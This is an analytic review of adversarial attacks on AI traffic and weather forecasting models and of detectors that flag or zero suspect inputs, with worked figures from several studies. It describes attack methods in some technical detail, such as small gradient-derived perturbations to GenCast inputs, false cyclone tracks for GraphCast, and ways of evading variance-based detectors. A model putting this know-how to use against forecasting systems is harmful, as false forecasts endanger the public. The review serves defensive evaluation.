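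The study also shows why a detector that catches simple attacks may do little against an informed attacker. When the researchers connected sensors by geographic distance instead of by streets, the detector still caught most simple attacks, but with five counters under attack, the reduction in worst-case damage fell from 39% to 9%. A distance-based check only requires nearby flows to look similar, which an attacker can arrange. Zhang's detector may have the same weakness, because it compares readings with neighbouring averages, and speed, unlike the number of people or vehicles, is not conserved at a junction.

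### Telling attacks from real congestion

A defence against false traffic jams must not treat real ones as attacks. Zhang ran the detector on the slowest quarter of the clean inputs and reports that it flagged 0% of them, with an average suspicion score of 0.01. The detector's scores separated attacks from these slow inputs almost perfectly.

This is good evidence that ordinary rush-hour congestion won't trigger the detector, but much weaker evidence about crashes, sudden closures and other rare events. Suppose one clean input in 1,000 contains such an event, and all of these inputs are in the slowest quarter. They would make up 0.4% of that quarter, so even a detector that flagged every one of them could have a false alarm rate that rounds to 0%. Zhang acknowledges that the detector could misjudge a genuine event that resembles an attack.

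The Melbourne study shows how badly a detector can perform when conditions change completely. Pedestrian counts fell by about 90% at the start of the pandemic, though there was no attack. A fixed threshold of five standard deviations flagged 83% of hours in the first month. A threshold that adjusted to recent data still flagged 42%, though it recovered within 19 days. If such a detector had been used to zero readings, it would have removed much of the evidence that the city had changed.

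The detector in Zhang's test separated false jams from real congestion almost perfectly, which also suggests that the false jams were poor imitations, even though Zhang argues that adversarial training can't reject the attack without also rejecting real congestion. A stronger test would replay a real jam recorded earlier on the same corridor, so that the false readings were as irregular as real traffic.

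### A false slowdown on a freeway

Zhang describes one PEMS-BAY example in detail. Traffic on a five-sensor freeway corridor is moving freely, and the attacker lowers the readings from 68.7 to 58.6 mph. The true speed during the forecast period is 68.1 mph. The table adds the five-mile travel time each forecast implies and includes a simple forecast that repeats the false reading.

| Forecast | Predicted speed (mph) | Error (mph) | Minutes for five miles |
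|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 68.1 | 0 | 4.4 |
| No defence | 31 | 37.1 | 9.7 |
| Adversarial training on this attack | 53.9 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| VetTraffic | 60.3 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Repeating the false reading | 58.6 | 9.5 | 5.1 |

Without a defence, a false drop of about 10 mph becomes a predicted drop of 37 mph. Zhang reports a 26% increase in predicted travel time, which matches the forecast after adversarial training. Predicted travel time would more than double without a defence and increase by 13% with VetTraffic.

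VetTraffic nearly halves the error left by adversarial training, but its forecast is only slightly better than repeating the false reading. The adversarially trained forecaster does worse than repetition, which shows that much of the damage came from the forecaster exaggerating the false slowdown. Repetition still isn't a good defence, because an attacker could report an even lower speed and the forecast would match it.

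The detector's suspicion score for the corridor rose from about 0 to 1, but the forecast was still 7.8 mph too low. The score was high partly because the false readings changed too smoothly over time. The attack penalized abrupt changes to make the readings look natural, but this helped the detector flag them. An attacker who noticed this could add some realistic variation.

### Tests of zeroing in traffic forecasting

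No published traffic study appears to test zeroing under attack. *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models* (2021) suggested filtering incoming data in real time for future research. Its attacks altered a few sensors to harm forecasts across the network, and they still worked on forecasters trained with drop regularisation, which randomly removes parts of a model or its data during training.

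Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Short-term Traffic Flow Prediction Method Considering Information Security for Connected Vehicles*, built a system that discards abnormal vehicle data, estimates the missing values from past averages and the last observation, and then forecasts traffic. They collected 30 minutes of data from vehicles and roadside sensors at a junction in Beijing. Network attacks motivated the work, but the researchers didn't simulate one. Their main result, an error reduction of up to 87.4%, comes from a comparison with other forecasting models, so it doesn't show how much repairing the data contributed.

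The direct tests of zeroing involve failed sensors rather than attacks. The table shows how raw zeros at random sensors affected the forecasters that Hamad and colleagues tested on PEMS04. It gives MAE in standard deviations, averaged over speed, vehicle counts and the share of time vehicles occupy each sensor.

| Forecaster | No sensors zeroed | 10% zeroed | 20% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2STGNN | 0.159 | 0.666 | 1.347 |
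| Mamba4Traffic | 0.167 | 0.320 | 0.466 |
| DCRNN | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.589 |
| Trafformer | 0.229 | 0.412 | 0.529 |

Zeroing a tenth of the sensors quadrupled the error of the previously most accurate forecaster. Hamad and colleagues treat forecasts as unusable once the error exceeds 0.33, or about 10% of the average reading. Mamba4Traffic exceeded that limit with about 11% of sensors zeroed, and the other three forecasters exceeded it with between 4% and 6% zeroed. A five-sensor corridor is less than 2% of this network, so zeroing it would probably keep the average error below the limit. But the average could hide a bad forecast for the corridor, as it does during the attack.

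These averages include forecasts for the zeroed sensors. With every sensor zeroed, Mamba4Traffic's error was 1.721. If a tenth of its forecasts were that bad and the rest were unaffected, the average would be 0.322, almost exactly the observed 0.320. Most of the added error may therefore have come from forecasts for the zeroed sensors. The same calculation for D2STGNN gives 0.553, well below the observed 0.666, which suggests that its forecasts for the other sensors also got worse.

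Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, measured this spread directly. They replaced the readings of failed sensors with each sensor's training average, which is the same as zeroing standardised data, and scored only the forecasts for sensors that never failed. Their forecaster combines all the sensors' information into one summary that it uses in every forecast, so a filled-in value at one sensor can affect the forecasts for the others.

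Their results imply that filling in half the sensors this way raised the MSE at the working sensors by 88% on the PEMS03 traffic network, 73% on PEMS04 and 17% on PEMS08. On PEMS03, the forecaster became less accurate than one that predicts each sensor from its own history alone. Zeros at other sensors would not affect that simpler forecaster, although its error was much higher than the first forecaster's when both had complete data.

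Their remedy leaves the shared summary intact by repairing the forecaster's internal description of each failed sensor. During training, the system hides random sensors and learns to predict their descriptions from the other sensors' descriptions. At forecast time, it receives a list of failed sensors and fills in their descriptions the same way. With half the sensors missing, the MSE rose by only about 2% on PEMS03 and 1% on PEMS04. On PEMS08 the MSE fell, which is odd and may partly reflect chance, since the researchers ran each test with only two random seeds.

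When the researchers withheld the list of failed sensors from the same trained system and used average readings instead, the MSE with half the sensors gone was 31% to 38% higher. As in Zhang's study, identifying the unreliable inputs helped the forecaster. But here the list was always correct and every remaining reading was genuine. If an attack detector supplied the list, the system would rebuild the missing descriptions partly from any false readings the detector had missed.

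## Weather forecasts: attacks that leave little to flag

An attack on a global weather forecast can use far smaller changes than the attacks on traffic or electricity forecasts, because the attacker has millions of inputs to alter. No published study appears to have zeroed flagged inputs to a weather forecasting model under attack. The available tests show only whether a detector would detect such an attack.

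Most AI weather models take their input from an analysis, a grid of estimated values that covers the globe, rather than directly from instruments. A weather service produces the analysis by blending observations with an earlier short-range forecast. GenCast, a Google model, takes two of these grids, predicts the weather 12 hours later, and feeds its predictions back in to forecast further ahead.

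### Small changes at every grid point

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on a version of GenCast whose grid has 65,160 points and more than 5 million values. The attacker knows the model's parameters and can change every value in both input grids. For each variable, the changes must average zero and their standard deviation must stay below a cap.

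GenCast starts each prediction from random noise and refines it in 40 steps, which is too many to calculate a gradient through. The attack uses a shortened version with two steps, one at high noise and one at low noise. It calculates the gradient, adjusts the perturbation and repeats this 50 times with fresh noise, so the result doesn't depend on one random start.

The researchers chose 100 populated places and a random time in 2022 for each, then altered the grids from two days earlier to produce a false extreme. At the cap, the attack raised the forecast wind speed by an average of 30.7 metres per second (111 km/h), the temperature by 24.6°C and 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm. It could also hide real events, removing the rain of Cyclone Amphan from a 2020 forecast and moving the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. An attempt to hide the 2006 European heat wave was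 less convincing because the altered forecast showed only 5 to 10°C around the North Sea.

### What "less than 0.1%" means

In the experiments, the attack alters values across the whole grid, although the paper's abstract describes it as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. That percentage is the amount of added noise relative to the background error, which is the typical difference between a short forecast and the analysis that follows it. The cap was 0.25%. On average, the attack needed about 0.08% to produce extreme wind or heat and less than 0.05% to produce extreme rain.

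The comparison with a single satellite is indirect. About 100 weather satellites contribute to ECMWF's analysis, so Imgrund and colleagues reasoned that an average one accounts for more than 1% of the observation error, and they set the cap well below that. A polar-orbiting satellite passes over each grid point about twice a day, so its data can influence the whole grid. But the researchers altered the finished analysis. They didn't test an attack through satellite data, which would have to get false data past the weather service's quality control and still produce the right pattern in every variable after blending.

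The size of the changes is also unclear. The paper gives the cap as a percentage of the background error's standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 1°C, the typical change is at most 0.0025°C. But if the percentage means an increase in variance, the square of the standard deviation, the typical change could reach 0.05°C.

Even the smaller figure can matter when millions of changes push the forecast in the same direction. Suppose a linear forecaster gives 5 million inputs a weight of 1 each, and their natural errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The errors mostly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of about 2,240. Changing every input by 0.0025 in the same direction shifts the forecast by 12,500, more than five times as much. GenCast isn't linear and its errors aren't independent, so the ratio is only illustrative. But a change of 0.0025 would hardly ever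 push a reading past a flagging threshold of two standard deviations.

### A test for extra variance

Imgrund and colleagues calculated how often a detector would notice the attack if it knew the exact variance of the natural errors, which no real operator does. Added noise makes the total variance slightly larger. A chi-square test looks for this increase by adding up the squared errors:

T = Σ (errorᵢ/σ)²

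Here σ is the known standard deviation of the natural errors. On clean data with n independent values, T has a mean of n and a standard deviation of √(2n). With 5 million values, the standard deviation is about 0.06% of the mean, so the test can't reliably detect increases in variance much smaller than this.

For each target, the researchers estimated how much noise an attack needed to produce an extreme forecast, then calculated the probability that it would be detected. They did the same for two older attacks: AdvDM, which targets image generators, and DP-Attacker, which targets robot controllers.

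| Attack | Wind | Temperature | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| New attack on GenCast | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The older attacks were easier to detect because they needed more noise to produce the same extremes.

The paper's account of the test doesn't give its significance level, which is the false alarm rate on clean data. But extra noise can only make an alarm more likely, so the false alarm rate can't be higher than the lowest detection rate, 0.20%. With two forecasts a day, that means no more than about one false alarm every 250 days.

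An operator might accept more false alarms than that. If every wind attack added the same amount of noise, allowing a false alarm rate of 5% would raise the detection rate from 3% to at least 26%, with a false alarm about every ten days. The detection rates are therefore low partly because the threshold is strict.

The results also suggest that the noise percentages refer to variance, because the reported alarm rates for wind and rain attacks differ by a factor of 15. If the percentages referred to standard deviation, noise at 0.25% would raise the variance by only 0.0006%, far too little for the test to detect, and wind and rain attacks within the cap would set off the alarm equally often.

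Imgrund and colleagues call this a best case for the defender. That is true of what the defender knows, but the test reduces the whole grid to a single number. The attack's changes follow a pattern calculated from the gradient, so a detector that checks how values relate to one another might find them even when the variance looks normal.

### Why an alarm wouldn't show what to zero

A positive chi-square test indicates that the grid as a whole has too much variance, but it doesn't identify the false values. If an attack raised the variance by 0.25%, natural errors would still make up more than 99.7% of T. An operator who zeroed the values with the largest errors would delete almost only natural ones, including readings from real storms like those of 1999.

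Zero would also be a bad stand-in for most weather readings. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) standardised global temperatures with a single average for all places and times, 278.27 kelvin (about 5°C). Zeroing a tropical reading of 30°C would therefore replace it with about 5°C, an error of roughly 25°C. The study's attack changed temperatures by only about 0.2°C on average, although it could change individual values much more.

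### High recall with many false alarms

*FABLE* is an attack that changes the forecast for a chosen place while keeping the input map realistic. It splits the input into a smooth part and fine detail, then makes most of its changes in the detail. For example, if two neighbouring readings are 20 and 21°C, it might change both to 20.5°C, which leaves their average the same.

The 2026 revision of the study tests three detectors on global temperature data. The first uses principal components. The second, an isolation forest, flags samples that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The third, local outlier factor, flags samples in unusually sparse regions of the data. All three evaluate whole input windows, and none zeroes any inputs.

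The study reports recall, the share of attacked windows that the detector caught, and precision, the share of flagged windows that were really attacked. The false alarm rate follows from these and the balance of the test data:

false alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × (attacked windows / clean windows)

| Detector | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate if half the windows are clean |
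|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 7% | 66% | 4% |
| Local outlier factor | 53% | 64% | 30% |
| Isolation forest | 95% | 65% | 51% |

The study doesn't state the ratio of clean to attacked windows, but its results narrow it down. For each of the six attacks tested, the isolation forest raised about one false alarm for every two attacked windows, so there must have been at least one clean window for every two attacked ones. Equal numbers seem most likely, since each attacked window has a clean original. If there were twice as many clean windows as attacked ones, the isolation forest's false alarm rate would be about 26%.

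Deng, Galib and colleagues conclude that detection requires more sophisticated methods such as isolation forests. But in a test with equal numbers of attacked and clean windows, the isolation forest caught 95% of the attacks and also flagged half of the clean windows. If one window in 1,000 were attacked, only about one flag in 540 would be correct. The principal-components detector raised few false alarms, but it flagged attacked windows only slightly more often than clean ones.

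*FABLE* also sacrificed some effectiveness to avoid detection. On the same data, its total error relative to the attacker's target forecast was 3.05, compared with 0.63 for ALA, an ordinary gradient attack. The principal-components detector caught only 9% of the ALA attacks, so *FABLE* was only slightly harder to detect.

### Concentrated attacks leave more to flag

Zeroing has a better chance against an attack that makes larger changes to fewer inputs. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered only the surface temperature, one of 20 variables in the forecasting model FourCastNet. They altered it across the whole globe in one version of the attack and only in a patch over South America in the other. A smoothness penalty kept the edges of the patch from standing out.

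Arif and colleagues describe the changes as smaller than random noise that the model tolerates. Their overall size was 57% of that noise for the global attack and 11% for the patch. But the noise was spread over all 20 variables and the whole globe, while the attacks altered only some of those values. Assuming standardised data, the typical change to an altered value was about 0.76 standard deviations in the global attack and 0.6 in the patch. That would be about 16 and 12°C with the standard deviation of 21°C in the *FABLE* temperature data.

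A comparison with a short earlier forecast should catch many changes that large and show where they are, but Arif and colleagues didn't test a detector. The patch attack also failed to reproduce its target temperatures, possibly because the forecaster mixes information from neighbouring regions.

### A detector trained on the attack

Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, tried to improve detection by giving a detector examples of the attack. Their attack, Cyc-Attack, alters the inputs to GraphCast, another Google forecaster, so that a separate program finds a tropical cyclone on a false track. It first works out a false forecast that would produce that track, then searches for inputs that make GraphCast produce a similar forecast. Each standardised input can change by up to three standard deviations.

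The attack produced about 65% of the desired tracks. In tests with Hurricane Zeta, it could shift the forecast onto a track an average of 240 km away, but not 755 km away.

The original detector uses principal components to reconstruct each of 11 groups of variables, such as surface pressure or wind at a certain height. It divides each group's reconstruction error by that group's normal error and averages the results. The improved detector gives more weight to groups whose errors rise most under attack, relative to their normal variation. Half the total weight is still divided equally, so every group affects the result.

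For example, suppose the only two groups are wind and temperature, and the attack raises the wind error by 2 standard deviations and the temperature error by 0.5. Wind accounts for 80% of the total increase, so its weight becomes 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, and temperature gets 0.35.

Deng, Santos and colleagues tested this on ten cyclones, learning the weights from nine and testing on the tenth each time.

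| Clean training scores below the threshold | Attacks caught by original detector | Attacks caught by improved detector |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 80% |
| 98% | 10% | 70% |
| 99% | 0% | 0% |

The detector raised no false alarms on the clean inputs for these cyclones. But with only ten cases, a detection rate of 80% is consistent with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence, because a detector that flags 5% of clean inputs, as the 95% threshold should, would raise none in ten tries about 60% of the time. At the strictest threshold, the extra training didn't help at all.

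The researchers also didn't rebuild the attack to evade the improved detector. An attacker who knew the new weights could move some of the changes into variables with less weight. That might weaken the attack, but only a test would show by how much. The improved detector still gives one score for the whole input. The group errors could suggest which variable is suspicious, but zeroing that variable across the globe would also delete a lot of good data.

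The Cyc-Attack results show that a detector that learns an attack's pattern can catch much more than one that doesn't, so Imgrund and colleagues' conclusion that statistical detection is not a viable defence is too broad. But those results don't show that such a detector would catch the attack on GenCast, which makes much smaller changes. To test this directly, researchers would train the detector on examples of that attack, then let the attacker adapt.

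### Models that read raw observations

An analysis merges many sources, so an operator can't easily trace a false value back to one instrument. Some newer forecasting models also take in observations directly. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that starts from two analysis grids and the 12 most recent hourly satellite images. The model learns to predict temperature and humidity at weather stations but doesn't take station readings as input, so a false station reading can affect its starting data only through the analysis.

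The satellite images are about an hour old when the model receives them and are at least five hours newer than the latest analysis. This makes the forecast more current, but the operator has no equally recent analysis to check the images against. Each image also stays in the input for 12 hourly forecasts, so a single false image could affect all 12.

Direct observations could make it easier to decide what to zero. *WeatherNext 3* predicts future satellite images along with the weather, so an operator could compare each new image with its prediction. The differences would show the time, place and channel of any unusual value. However, a fast-growing storm could also produce large differences, and earlier false images could distort the predictions.

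Direct observations could help attackers too. Imgrund and colleagues point out that once AI handles the blending step as well, an attacker could calculate the gradient for each observation instead of working out how it would change the analysis. More frequent forecasts would also speed up black-box attacks. By their estimate, 1,000 queries to a model that runs every 12 hours would take about 500 days. With hourly forecasts, as in *WeatherNext 3*, they would take about 42 days.

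Other models don't use an analysis at all. *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations* (2024) describes a global approach with no separate blending step. Rasp and colleagues list *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) among regional models that read observations directly. These models don't get the quality control that comes with an analysis, so their operators have to provide their own. There appears to be no published test of how any of them responds to false or zeroed observations.

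### Proposed remedies

Imgrund and colleagues suggest running a traditional physics-based forecast whenever an AI model predicts extreme weather. This could expose a false storm but not a hidden one, because the check wouldn't run if an attack had removed the storm from the AI forecast. A disagreement between the two forecasts wouldn't prove an attack, since AI models sometimes predict real extremes earlier than physics-based models do.

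They expect adversarial training to take too much computation for large weather models or to make them less accurate, but they recommend testing new models against attacks like theirs. Deng, Galib and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest training on *FABLE* examples paired with the correct forecasts. Neither study tested adversarial training.

Imgrund and colleagues recommend that military and space operations use only trusted data sources, even if this makes forecasts somewhat less accurate. They also argued in 2025 that weather services should delay large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust the data. By 2026, *WeatherNext 3* and an AI model from ECMWF were in regular operation.

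Like zeroing, excluding an untrusted satellite discards data instead of repairing it. But the decision depends on who controls the satellite, so an attacker can't avoid exclusion by keeping the false readings small.
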